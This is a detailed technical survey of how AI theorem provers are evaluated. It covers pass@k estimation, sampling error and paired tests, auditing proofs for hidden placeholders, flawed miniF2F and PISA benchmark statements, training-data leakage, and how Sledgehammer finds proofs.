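The Kimina proofs show how much the rule on native evaluation can change a score. If all 197 proofs count, the model solves 80.7% of the 244 test problems, the score its developers reported. If only the 186 that pass the strict test count, it solves 76.2%. The true score under the strict rule may be somewhat higher, because the developers allowed up to 8,192 attempts per problem and another attempt may have succeeded without native evaluation. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scores 88.9% under both rules, so its lead over Kimina-Prover grows from about 8 percentage points to almost 13 under the strict rule.

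Hidden placeholders can have a larger effect. Vamshi and Yang ran the small DeepSeek and Goedel models on the 659 problems of PutnamBench, using both ordinary whole-proof sampling and a tree search that writes the same number of complete proofs. They first counted the problems with a proof that compiled and did not visibly contain `sorry`, then removed the proofs that turned out to depend on a placeholder.

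| Model and method | 32 attempts, before audit | 32 attempts, after audit | 128 attempts, before audit | 128 attempts, after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, whole proofs | 13 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, tree search | 27 | 16 | 44 | 25 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, whole proofs | 18 | 18 | 22 | 22 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, tree search | 26 | 26 | 36 | 36 |

Before the audit, DeepSeek's model with tree search appears to solve 44 problems to Goedel's 36, but after it DeepSeek's count falls to 25 while Goedel's stays at 36. Going from 32 to 128 whole proofs seems to gain DeepSeek's model five problems, but only one of those gains remains after the audit. These counts come from single runs, so a difference of one or two problems means little, but the reversal between the two models is much larger.

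Sources differ on which versions of Lean have the flaw. One forum user found that Lean gave no warning about such proofs only up to version 4.12, whereas Ammanamanchi and colleagues say version 4.20 fixed the flaw. They may be describing different parts of the problem. Vamshi and Yang used Lean 4.15, and their findings match another user's test in that version, where an invalid theorem of this kind existed but depended on a placeholder. In either case, using a newer version of Lean is not a substitute for listing the axioms.

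Changing the version can also cause correct proofs to fail. A forum user re-ran DeepSeek's released miniF2F proofs in Lean 4.19, and 73 of them no longer worked. That would lower the score on the two halves of miniF2F combined from about 90% to about 75%. Most of the 73 failed because the library had renamed theorems they cite, and seven worked again once the user raised a limit on recursion. A model that learned from an older library therefore loses points when researchers test it with a newer one, even if its mathematics is correct.

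Keeping the old version of Lean can also make some problems unusable. Ren and colleagues had to leave out nine PutnamBench problems that do not work in Lean 4.9.0, so they tested their model on the other 649. They still reported its score out of all 658, which counts the nine omitted problems as failures.

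## Proof rate under a fixed number of samples

Suppose a benchmark has $M$ theorems, and a method may spend a budget $B$ on each. Let $R_i$ be 1 if the method finds an accepted proof of theorem $i$ within that budget and 0 if it does not. The proof rate is

$$\text{proof rate}(B)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}R_i .$$

This definition fits any method, because $B$ can stand for seconds, search steps or complete proofs. In whole-proof generation the budget is a number of samples, $k$, which allows a more precise definition. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a single sampled proof of theorem $i$ passes the checker. If the samples are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$, so the expected proof rate is

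$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^k\Big].$$

The proof rate from a single run of $k$ samples per theorem varies around this value by chance.

The formula uses a separate probability for each theorem, and replacing these with their average badly overestimates the proof rate for multiple samples. Ren and colleagues report that the large DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model, in its reasoning mode, proves 61.9% of the miniF2F test problems with one sample and 82.4% with 32. If every problem had a 61.9% chance of being proved per sample, two samples would be enough for 85%. Extra samples help much less than that because the model almost always proves some problems and almost never proves others.

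### Estimating pass@k

The simplest estimate comes from drawing exactly $k$ proofs of each theorem and recording whether any of them passes. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on testing models that write Python, traces pass@k to work by Kulal and colleagues in 2019 and notes that this simple version has high variance. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, gives a better estimate. The researcher draws $n$ samples, where $n$ is at least $k$, and counts the number $c$ that pass. The estimate for that theorem is

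$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

and the average over all theorems estimates pass@k. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain only failures. Any such group is as good as a fresh draw of $k$ samples, so the average over all the groups is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over repeated experiments.

For example, suppose that 2 of 64 sampled proofs pass and the researcher wants pass@16. A random group of 16 leaves out the first correct proof with probability 48/64, and then leaves out the second with probability 47/63. The estimate is

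$$1-\frac{48}{64}\cdot\frac{47}{63}\approx 0.44.$$

Estimating $p$ as $2/64$ and putting that into the formula for pass@k gives $1-(1-2/64)^{16}\approx 0.40$. This is lower than the value for drawing 16 proofs from the pool without replacement, because the formula amounts to drawing with replacement, so some draws repeat a proof.

A smaller example confirms that the second method's estimates are too low on average. Suppose a theorem has $p=0.5$ and we draw two samples to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75. Zero, one or two samples pass with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The formula with $c/n$ then gives 0, 0.75 or 1, which averages 0.625. The unbiased estimate gives 0, 1 or 1, which averages 0.75. *The Retry Tax* (2026), a paper on repeated attempts at the same task, traces the error to the shape of the curve $1-(1-p)^k$. The curve flattens as $p$ grows, so overestimating $p$ raises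 the result by less than underestimating $p$ by the same amount lowers it.

When $n=k$, the unbiased estimate is 1 if any sample passed and 0 otherwise, the same as the simple version. Drawing more than $k$ samples lowers its standard deviation. For a theorem with $p=0.05$, pass@16 is about 0.56, but the estimate from a single set of 16 samples is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.50. Applying the unbiased formula to 64 samples reduces the standard deviation to 0.21, compared with 0.25 from splitting them into four sets of 16 and averaging the results.

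Published scores use the same name for both versions. Leang and colleagues report the fraction of problems for which at least one of $N$ samples passes. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), another Lean prover, uses the unbiased estimate for its whole-proof mode. Neither version favours a model on average, but scores from the simple version vary more by chance.

Both versions depend on the attempts being independent, or at least on their order making no difference. Whole-proof sampling meets this condition because the model receives the same prompt each time and learns nothing from earlier failures. Repeated proofs don't violate the condition, since a model can write the same proof twice by chance. If a later attempt receives feedback from an earlier one, the formula no longer applies, and *The Retry Tax* says that researchers have to evaluate the attempts in order or model the sequence. Li and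 Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, estimate the results of independent attempts from a pool of 640 samples per problem, but they run ten separate sequences per problem for each method that shows the model its earlier failures.

### How rankings change with the number of samples

Suppose model A has a 0.5 probability per sample of proving each theorem in half of a benchmark and can never prove the rest, while model B has a 0.05 probability per sample of proving each theorem in the benchmark.

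| Samples per theorem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 46.9% | 18.5% |
| 16 | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| 64 | 50.0% | 96.2% |

Model A's proof rate is five times Model B's with one sample but only about half of Model B's with 64. Model B overtakes Model A between 13 and 14 samples. Model A is therefore the better choice for a user who can make only one attempt, and Model B for a user who can make 64. A single score cannot show which model is better at every number of samples.

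A milder such reversal occurred in tests of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Ren and colleagues tested the 671-billion-parameter model in its quick mode, without written reasoning, and the 7-billion-parameter model with reasoning. With one sample, the large model scored 59.5% and the small one 58.6%, a difference well within the run-to-run variation. The small model led by 75.6% to 73.8% with 32 samples and by 82.0% to 78.3% with 8,192.

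The gap between two models can also widen with more samples while their ranking stays the same. The first 72-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover scored 52.9% with one sample, and its 7-billion-parameter distilled version scored 52.5%. With 1,024 samples, the scores were 77.9% and 70.8%. The extra parameters seem to have helped mainly on problems that the models only occasionally prove.

### What a large number of samples hides

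A proof checker automatically identifies any correct proof among 8,192 attempts, so the user can ignore the failures. A theorem proved on attempt 8,000 is as well established as one proved on the first. In many other uses of language models, so many attempts would be of little use because someone would have to find the correct one.

Mathematics in ordinary language usually needs some substitute for the proof checker. Ren and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 15 competition problems to solve in ordinary language and took the most common answer among 16 attempts, which was correct on 8 problems. Voting works for short numerical answers, but two correct proofs can look completely different. Voting also usually rejects a correct answer that appears only once in 16 attempts, whereas a correct formal proof counts even if it appears only once in 8,192.

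This argument requires a sound checker. If each attempt has a small probability $q$ of passing because of a flaw in the checker, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes this way is $1-(1-q)^k$, which grows with $k$ just as the chance of a real proof does. In Vamshi and Yang's audit, the small DeepSeek model's false successes with whole proofs doubled between 32 and 128 attempts.

A high pass@k is also a poor measure of reliability. With 8,192 attempts, a model that succeeds on a theorem about once in 12,000 tries has an even chance of proving it. In its best miniF2F result, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 217 of 244 problems, but with one attempt per problem it would prove about 151 on average.

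It is easy to overlook how much computation this many attempts can require. Ren and colleagues report that the large model writes an average of 6,752 tokens per attempt on these problems. Running all 8,192 attempts on every problem would produce about 13.5 billion tokens. A program can avoid most of this by stopping work on a problem once a proof passes. But the 27 problems the model never proved would still require about 1.5 billion tokens, and probably more if hard problems lead to longer reasoning.

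With early stopping, a theorem with success probability $p$ takes on average $(1-(1-p)^k)/p$ attempts. In the example above, with a limit of 64, model A needs two attempts on average for a theorem it can prove and uses all 64 on one it cannot, for an average of 33. Model B averages 19, even though each of its attempts is far less likely to succeed on average. *The Retry Tax* accordingly reports the average number of attempts alongside the share of tasks completed.

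A proof rate measured with few samples does not establish what the rate would be with many more. Jiang, He and colleagues (2025), in *FATE*, tested eight models on 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam. None proved any problem in 64 attempts per problem. For any one model, 6,400 failures make it unlikely that its average success probability exceeds about 1 in 2,100. Yet if every problem had exactly that probability, 8,192 attempts per problem would prove about 98% of them. The test with 64 attempts doesn't rule out this outcome, though it is implausible, partly because 38 of the problems use definitions missing from Lean's library, and the probabilities surely differ widely between problems.

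### Sampling error

Even with a fixed $k$, a proof rate is uncertain because the model's samples are random and because the benchmark contains only some of the theorems that researchers care about. If the theorems are a random sample from a larger population, the standard error of a proof rate $r$ is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{M}} .$$

A rate of 48% on the 6,336 PISA theorems, close to Baldur's result with 64 samples, has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. A rate of 93% on the 244 miniF2F test problems has a standard error of 1.6 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the miniF2F result is compatible with a true rate from about 90% to 96%.

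The variation between runs on the same problems is usually smaller. For the large DeepSeek model, Ren and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.6 points with one sample, 0.6 with 32 and 0.3 with 1,024. The deviation shrinks because, with many samples, most problems are solved either in nearly every run or in almost none. They report no deviation for 8,192 samples, presumably because they ran that experiment only once.

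A deviation of 0.3 points means that the score would typically change by less than one problem if the experiment were repeated on the same 244 problems. The standard error of 1.6 points reflects uncertainty about how the model would do on other problems of the same kind. Drawing more samples per theorem reduces the first uncertainty but cannot remove the second. Reducing the second requires more theorems. The standard error formula may understate the second uncertainty, because benchmark problems are not a random sample and some closely resemble each other.

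### Current scores on miniF2F

The following scores are for whole-proof models that write each attempt from scratch. The last column gives the score at the largest budget as a number of problems out of 244.

| Prover | 32 attempts | 1,024 attempts | Largest budget | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 89.8% | 92.6% | 93.03% with 2,048 | 227 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% with 8,192 | 225 |
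| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 84.6% | 87.9% | 90.2% with 8,192 | 220 |
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 86.1% | 88.1% | 89.8% with 2,048 | 219 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% with 8,192 | 217 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% with 8,192 | 200 |

Developers tend to advertise the score at their largest budget, and these budgets differ by a factor of four. The 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras model leads the 8-billion-parameter Goedel model at both 32 and 1,024 attempts. It falls one problem behind in the last column only because its developers stopped at 2,048 attempts. It is better to compare scores at equal budgets, though this still doesn't account for differences in model size and proof length.

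Pythagoras-Prover-32B appears to hold the highest whole-proof score. LongCat-Flash-Prover's whole-proof mode reaches 84.4% with 32 attempts. Higher scores come from systems that also break problems into parts or revise failed proofs. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), lists three results above 93%, all from such systems, including Seed-Prover's 243 of 244 problems. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) reports that its system has since proved all 244, with guidance in ordinary language and additional samples on two problems. miniF2F is therefore close to solved, and a whole-proof score of 93% is not the limit of what AI can prove.

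The label pass@k is unreliable outside whole-proof sampling, where one attempt can involve more than generating a single proof. Goedel-Architect solves 242 problems at "pass@1" with up to eight revisions of its plan for the proof. OProver-8B reaches 91.8% at pass@32 with rounds of feedback from Lean, and *OProver* (2026) reports 87.7% for the first round alone. Kripner and Straka (2026) report 50.8% in *NanoProof* with 16 attempts, each of which is a search through many proof steps.

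### Comparing two provers on the same theorems

Pythagoras-Prover-32B solved two more problems than Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a lead of 0.8 percentage points. Each score has a standard error of more than 1.6 points. A paired test is better than comparing two separate intervals because both provers attempted the same problems and mostly succeed and fail on the same ones. The paired test looks only at the problems on which they disagree.

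Let $b$ be the number of theorems that only the first prover proves and $c$ the number that only the second proves. (This $c$ is not the number of accepted samples above.) The difference between the proof rates is $(b-c)/M$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c}/M$. If the provers were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss. The p-value of the exact McNemar test is the probability that fair tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

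*Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) uses this test to compare two ways of training a step-level model. Of 408 Lean theorems, 29 were proved only with the paper's training method and 12 only with standard training. The gain is 17 theorems, or 4.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 7.2 and a p-value of 0.012. With a smaller search budget and 458 theorems, the counts were 10 and 1. The gain was only 2.0 points, but the p-value was again 0.012 because a 10-to-1 split is about as unlikely by chance as a 29-to-12 split.

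The same test applies to results from Leang and colleagues, who reran the Goedel models to compare them with their own. Pythagoras-Prover-32B proved eight problems that Goedel-Prover-V2-32B did not, and missed one that Goedel proved. The difference is seven problems, or 2.9 percentage points. Its paired standard error is 1.2 points, and the exact test gives a p-value of 0.04. Treating the two scores as independent would raise the standard error to almost 3 points and make the difference look like noise.

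That is some evidence that the Pythagoras model is better, but it is fragile. If Goedel had proved one of the eight problems in another run, the p-value would be 0.07. The four models that Leang and colleagues compared all failed on the same 22 problems and all succeeded on another 203, so they differed on only 19 of the 244. The comparison also used fewer than 2,048 attempts per problem. With its full budget, Pythagoras-Prover-32B fails on only 17 problems.

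The two-problem gap between the headline scores of 227 and 225 is too small to be statistically significant under the test. The p-value would be lowest if Pythagoras proved two problems that Goedel missed and Goedel proved none that Pythagoras missed. Even then it would be 0.5, and any additional disagreements would raise it. Pythagoras also leads with 32 and with 1,024 attempts, but those results come from the same problems, so they are not separate confirmations. The headline comparison does support a claim about efficiency, because Pythagoras-Prover-32B matched Goedel's best score with a quarter of the attempts.

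The ten-problem lead over DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is more convincing. It would be statistically significant if no more than 20 problems were proved by only one of the two models. Pythagoras fails on 17 problems and DeepSeek on 27, so this requires both to fail on at least 12 of the same problems. That seems likely because strong provers often fail on the same problems, but confirming it would require a list of the problems each model proved.

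McNemar's test requires a yes-or-no result from each method on each theorem. When researchers have instead estimated a probability for each theorem from many samples, they can use a paired bootstrap. They repeatedly draw a random set of theorems from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference between the two methods each time. The spread of these differences gives a confidence interval. The comparison remains paired because each draw uses the same theorems for both methods.

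Li and Li used this procedure to compare two ways of spending 64 attempts on 11 difficult miniF2F problems. One method led by 18.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 41.8 points. When a single problem was left out, the estimated lead ranged from 12.1 to 25.1 points, depending on the problem. The result depended heavily on the choice of problems because there were only 11, even though one side of the comparison used hundreds of samples per problem.

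## The theorems used for testing

Testing the same method on different theorems can change its proof rate considerably. Baldur proves 50.0% of the PISA test theorems from computer science projects but only 41.9% of those from mathematics projects. First and Ringer suspect that premise selection matters more in mathematics, and Baldur has no separate tool for it. If PISA contained only mathematics, Baldur's proof rate would be about six percentage points lower.

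### PISA

PISA stands for Portal to ISAbelle and was originally the name of a program that lets other software run Isabelle. According to *PISA (Portal to ISAbelle)*, the developers also used the program to extract collections of proofs, and researchers now use the name for the benchmark as well.

The theorems come from Isabelle's own library and from the Archive of Formal Proofs as it stood on 22 October 2021. Jiang and colleagues put the whole Isabelle library into the training set because any other project might build on it. They split the Archive's theorems into 95% for training, 1% for validation and 4% for testing.

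Researchers have since tested their methods on different parts of that 4%. To test Thor, Jiang and colleagues drew 3,000 theorems at random. To test Baldur, First and Ringer took all 6,633 test entries and removed the 297 that begin with the Isabelle command `lemmas`, which only names facts that someone has already proved. This left 6,336 theorems. Counting the removed entries as failures would have lowered Baldur's best proof rate from 47.9% to 45.8%.

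*Magnushammer* (Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2023) tests a neural premise-selection method on 1,000 PISA theorems, which it describes as the same 1,000 that Jiang and colleagues used. The Thor paper gives the number as 3,000, so the smaller set may be part of the larger one.

Random samples of this size don't favour any method, although each can shift a proof rate by a percentage point or two. Sledgehammer proves 25.7% of the test theorems in the Thor paper and 38.3% in the Magnushammer paper. That gap is too large to come from the choice of theorems alone, so most of it must come from differences in Sledgehammer's setup.

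### Neighbouring proofs in the training data

PISA is split by theorem, so theorems from the same file can end up in both the training and test sets. With 95% of the theorems in training, the theorems just before and just after a test theorem are both in the training data about nine times in ten.

This matters because neighbouring theorems are often nearly identical. *LeanDojo* (2023), which introduced a benchmark taken from Lean's mathematical library, gives an example about quaternions, an extension of the complex numbers. Two consecutive lemmas state that

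$$\overline{\bar a\, b}=\bar b\, a \qquad\text{and}\qquad \overline{a\,\bar b}=b\,\bar a .$$

Both lemmas have the same one-line proof, which rewrites the goal using the rule for conjugating a product and the fact that conjugating twice changes nothing. A model that has memorised the proof of one can prove the other without further reasoning.

CoqGym, a benchmark for Rocq, uses a project-wise split instead, so training and test theorems come from different projects. First and Ringer argue that both kinds of split are useful. A theorem-wise split estimates how much a tool would help someone extending an existing project, where adapting a nearby proof is a good way to work, while a project-wise split estimates how much it would help someone starting a new project.

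PISA's split makes the test somewhat too easy even for the first of these uses. The training data can include proofs that come later in the file than the test theorem, which a person writing the file from top to bottom would not have yet. *DAPS* (2026), a paper on premise selection for Lean, takes an intermediate approach and holds out whole files.

First and Ringer did not test Baldur on a project-wise split, but *LeanDojo* shows how much the choice of split can affect proof rate by comparing a random split with one in which every test proof uses at least one premise that no training proof uses. ReProver is the paper's own step-level prover, and `tidy` is a Lean tactic that tries a fixed set of heuristics.

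| Method | Random split | New-premise split |
|---|---|---|
| `tidy` | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4, proposing single steps | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |

The theorems in the new-premise test must be harder in themselves, because `tidy`, which learns nothing from the training data, loses more than three quarters of its successes there. This is partly because the split leaves out every theorem whose proof needs no premises. ReProver loses 25 points, or about half of its successes. Memorisation of neighbours probably contributes to that loss, but these figures don't show how much.

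### Versions of miniF2F

miniF2F has no training theorems, so researchers don't have to choose a split between training and test data. They do have to choose a version. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used ones:

- the original release, whose Lean statements are in Lean 3;
- the version released with *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), a paper on proving theorems in Isabelle;
- a Lean 4 translation that the researcher Kaiyu Yang maintains;
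- the version from Kimina-Prover's developers;
- the version from the company Harmonic.

They add that papers often don't specify which version they used. Researchers working in Isabelle have also made their own corrections. For instance, Liu and colleagues tested ProofAug on a test set they curated themselves.

The versions differ in quality. Using automatic checks, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found 13 provable faults in an early copy of Yang's translation, 6 in a later copy and none in Harmonic's version. Yet few researchers use Harmonic's version, because Harmonic also changed which problems belong to the validation and test halves. This is a serious difficulty for models trained on validation problems, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2, because a test on Harmonic's split would probably include problems they had trained on. In May 2025, after Rute described this difficulty on the Lean forum,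 another user combined Harmonic's statements with the original split.

Even small differences between versions can matter, since only two problems separate the two highest whole-proof scores.

### False and vacuous statements

One faulty miniF2F problem, `mathd_algebra_275`, asks for the value of $(\sqrt[4]{11})^{6x+2}$ if $(\sqrt[4]{11})^{3x-3}=\tfrac15$. Since $6x+2=2(3x-3)+8$, the answer is $\left(\tfrac15\right)^2\cdot 11^2=\tfrac{121}{25}$. The version from Kimina-Prover's developers stated it like this:

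```
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
  -- the assumption:
  (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
  -- the claim:
  ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25
```

Lean treats the numbers in the exponent `1 / 4` as natural numbers because nothing marks them as real, so it rounds the quotient down to 0. The assumption then requires a power of $11^0=1$ to equal $\tfrac15$. This is impossible, so the theorem is vacuously true, and a single tactic that evaluates the arithmetic proves it.

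Thomas Zhu reported the error in *ProverBench* (Rute, 2025), a thread on the Lean forum. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had "solved" the problem by deriving a contradiction from the assumption. Its proof is valid, so an audit such as ProofGate would not catch the error. Kimina-Prover had not solved the problem. Its developers corrected their version of the problem the day Zhu reported the error, and Harmonic's version was already correct.

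Other faulty statements are false, so no prover can solve them. Correcting a false statement can only raise a score, while correcting a vacuous statement, or one easier than the original problem, will usually lower the score or leave it unchanged. The net effect depends on how many faults of each kind a benchmark has. Rute guessed that false statements outnumber vacuous ones in miniF2F, so a corrected version might raise scores.

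Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) tested this on a larger scale in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*. They changed more than 300 of the 488 Lean statements so that each matches the ordinary-language version of its problem, and ran five whole-proof models with 32 attempts per problem. All five scored lower on the corrected test problems. The table shows how many problems two of the models each solved before and after the corrections. The row for other problems is the total minus the three groups, assuming the groups do not overlap.

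| Original statement | Problems | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Goedel-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 8 |
| Simplified | 40 | 36 → 29 | 37 → 33 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37 → 27 | 42 → 36 |
| Other | 146 | 106 → 105 | 121 → 104 |
| All | 244 | 179 → 166 | 200 → 181 |

Rute's reasoning about false statements was correct but incomplete. Both models gained several problems that had been impossible, but they lost more because many of the original statements had been too easy. In some, for example, the translation had left out part of the problem or added a helpful assumption. The three groups account for nearly the whole change in the results of DeepSeek's model. They account for a net loss of only two problems for Goedel-Prover-V2, whose other 17 losses are in the remaining group. Some statements in that group also changed, but it isn't clear why only Goedel-Prover-V2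 did so much worse on them.

Errors in a benchmark can also lower the proof rate by making problems unprovable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 unprovable problems from four benchmarks and corrected them by hand. Two provers, which had necessarily scored 0 out of 20 on the originals, then solved 3 and 2 of the corrected problems. The gains are small, but every unprovable problem lowers the maximum score that any prover can reach.

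A statement can also be true but harder to prove than intended. Lean defines division by zero to be zero, so in one miniF2F problem with nested fractions, a prover has to deal with values of $x$ that a human contestant would exclude at once. The forum user who pointed this out in Rute's thread had not managed to get DeepSeek's model to prove the statement.

The number of statements counted as faulty depends on the standard used. *Discover and Prove* (2026) reports about 15 mismatches in miniF2F, while Ospanov and colleagues made 300 changes, partly to restore difficulty that the translations had removed. Both papers criticize statements that include the answer, such as `mathd_algebra_275`, which states that it is $\tfrac{121}{25}$. Goedel-Prover-V2's score fell further, from 74.2% to 72.5%, when Ospanov and colleagues made the models find or choose the answer themselves.

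It is also hard to know when a benchmark is free of errors. Ospanov and colleagues say they have a formal proof of every corrected problem, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that their automatic checks found three counterexamples in each of the two versions by Ospanov and colleagues. The same statement cannot have both a proof and a counterexample, so the two teams may have examined different releases.

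### Leakage into pretraining data

Even a careful split controls only the fine-tuning data. Models are usually pretrained on a vast amount of public text, which may include the test proofs. First and Ringer warn of this problem with Baldur. The pretraining data of Minerva, the model they started from, did not include the PISA dataset, but it did include code, some of which may be Isabelle proofs that are also in PISA. Thor has a similar problem because Jiang and colleagues pretrained its language model on text from GitHub and arXiv.

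The risk is easier to document for miniF2F. *miniCTX* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of recent Lean theorems, reports that the original miniF2F repository contains full solutions to 72 of the 244 test problems. Another 12 have solutions in other public collections, so at least a third of the test problems had published formal proofs by 2024.

A model that saw a proof in training may still be unable to reproduce it. GPT-4 had probably seen many of the proofs in LeanDojo's benchmark, but it did much worse than ReProver, a far smaller model. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar argument against keeping benchmark proofs private, pointing out that the best provers still failed on most of miniF2F's International Mathematical Olympiad problems after proofs of them had become public. That evidence is now out of date, because AI systems have since proved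 every miniF2F test problem, and nobody can tell from their scores how much the public proofs helped.

Rewording problems is one way to look for memorisation. For *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026), experts rewrote 30 advanced problems so that they looked different but required the same mathematics. One rewrite replaced an explicit formula for the set of weighted averages of three points with the phrase "the smallest convex set containing" those points. Most models solved the original problems substantially more often than the reworded ones. Familiar wording is one explanation, and it might also account for some of the 17 problems that Goedel-Prover-V2 lost. But new wording can also call for different definitions from Lean's library, which can make a proof harder even for a model that has memorised nothing.

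Developers can also search their own training data for test problems, but these searches differ widely in what they count as a match. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) counts a formal statement only if it is identical after removing names and formatting. This search found 29 of 2,137 test problems (1.4%), which is a minimum because the search misses reworded copies. Leang and colleagues discarded any training example that shared a sequence of five Lean tokens with a test problem, or whose proof had nearly the same pattern of tactics. A developer who starts from another company's model usually can't search that model's original training data.

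New theorems avoid the problem only until developers train models on more recent data. *miniCTX* includes only theorems written after a cut-off date, and *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) uses Lean projects that became public after the tested models' training data ended.

A private benchmark can stay useful for longer. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) contains Lean versions of 200 graduate-level problems, but only a few samples are published. This keeps the other formal statements and proofs out of public training data. However, the problems come from textbooks and university exams, so a model may still have been trained on solutions in ordinary language.

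Keeping the theorem statements private also makes errors harder to find. Zhu was able to find the fault in `mathd_algebra_275` because the file was public. To compensate, Ravi and colleagues sensibly had at least one other person review each statement, but outsiders can't check the result.

### Percentages from Isabelle, Lean and Rocq

In 2023, the best prover for Rocq, Diva, proved 33.8% of its benchmark, while Baldur proved 47.9% of its own in Isabelle. First and Ringer did not conclude that Baldur was the better prover. The theorems differed, as did the amount and quality of the training data. Proofs may also be harder to generate in one language than in the other. Diva's benchmark was also split by project, so Diva could not learn from neighbouring proofs as Baldur could.

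The proof assistants also differ in their automatic tools. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* describes a system in which a model outlines a proof and Isabelle's automated provers fill the gaps. Without those provers, the system's proof rate on the miniF2F test problems falls from 39.3% to 30.3%. Lean's tactics have a similar effect. In *miniCTX*, one model proves 41.2% of a set of textbook exercises with Lean's standard automation and 27.5% without it. A proof rate therefore depends on the proof assistant's tools as well as the model, which is why *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* treats Lean results as not directly comparable with its own.

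miniF2F removes one difference by stating the same problems in several systems. It can't remove the differences in automation and training data, and each translation can have its own errors.

Ranking methods by proof rate could be misleading when they were tested on different theorems. *Guided Proof Search Using Large Language Models and Lemma Extraction in Coq* reports that GPT-4 wrote accepted whole proofs in Rocq for 66.44% of 724 theorems from *Software Foundations*, a textbook on program verification. That is far above Baldur's 47.9%, but the theorems seem much easier. CoqHammer, Rocq's counterpart to Sledgehammer, proved 78.73% of them without a language model, about twice Sledgehammer's best rate on PISA. The two tools differ, so this comparison is only a rough guide to difficulty. GPT-4 may also have seen solutions to the textbook's exercises during training.

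The researchers then added lemma extraction. When a proof failed, their program turned the part that had failed into a separate lemma and asked GPT-4 to prove that, repeating the process if necessary. This raised the proof rate to 79.42%, which the paper calls a 19.54% improvement. That figure is relative to the original rate:

$$\frac{79.42-66.44}{66.44}\approx 19.5\%.$$

The gain is 13 percentage points, or 94 theorems. Relative gains look more impressive when the starting point is low. For Phind CodeLlama, a much smaller model, the paper reports an improvement of 103.23%, so its proof rate roughly doubled. With lemma extraction, GPT-4 proved only five more theorems than CoqHammer.

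Results within Rocq also vary widely between projects. Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 failed on 520 of the 579 theorems in Verdi, a project that verifies distributed systems. GPT-3.5 is weaker than GPT-4, so the theorems are not the only reason for the difference. But results still differed when Bayazıt and colleagues ran the same models on Verdi and on 187 theorems about a Haskell library. For example, the preceding file text helped more in Verdi, and the models were less likely to reproduce the original human proofs in the Haskell project.

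## How Sledgehammer and Thor find proofs, and with what budgets

Sledgehammer's two proof rates on PISA, 25.7% and 38.3%, come from running the same tool in different ways. A researcher can change its time limit, its external provers and the number of premises it passes to them, and can run it several times on one theorem. Thor also has its own limits, because it may call Sledgehammer repeatedly during a single search.

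### The steps of a Sledgehammer call

*Sledgehammering Without ATPs* (ATPs are automatic theorem provers) divides a call into five steps:

1. A relevance filter ranks the available premises and keeps those that seem most useful for the goal, typically a few hundred.
2. Sledgehammer translates the goal and these premises from Isabelle's logic into one that the external provers accept, usually a simpler one.
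3. Several provers, such as E, Vampire and Z3, work on the problem in parallel.
4. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer extracts the list of premises it used and tries to shorten the list by running the prover again with fewer.
5. Sledgehammer tries Isabelle's own tactics with the remaining premises until one of them proves the goal.

In the paper's example, the filter selects 1,024 premises, E finds a proof that uses three of them, and two turn out to be enough. The user receives a single call to `simp` with those two premises added.

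Sledgehammer keeps almost nothing of an external proof except its premises. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) reports that Isabelle's developers did not want to trust the external provers, but that the justifications these provers printed were hard to interpret and often ambiguous. In *Sledgehammer* (2022), Paulson recalls that his group tried and failed to translate the external proofs into Isabelle. The group instead imported Metis, a weaker prover that Joe Hurd had designed for use inside proof assistants, and gave it only the premises from the external proof. With so few premises, Metis could usually find its own proof. *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2025) describes how the `metis` tactic then repeats that proof step by step through Isabelle's kernel.

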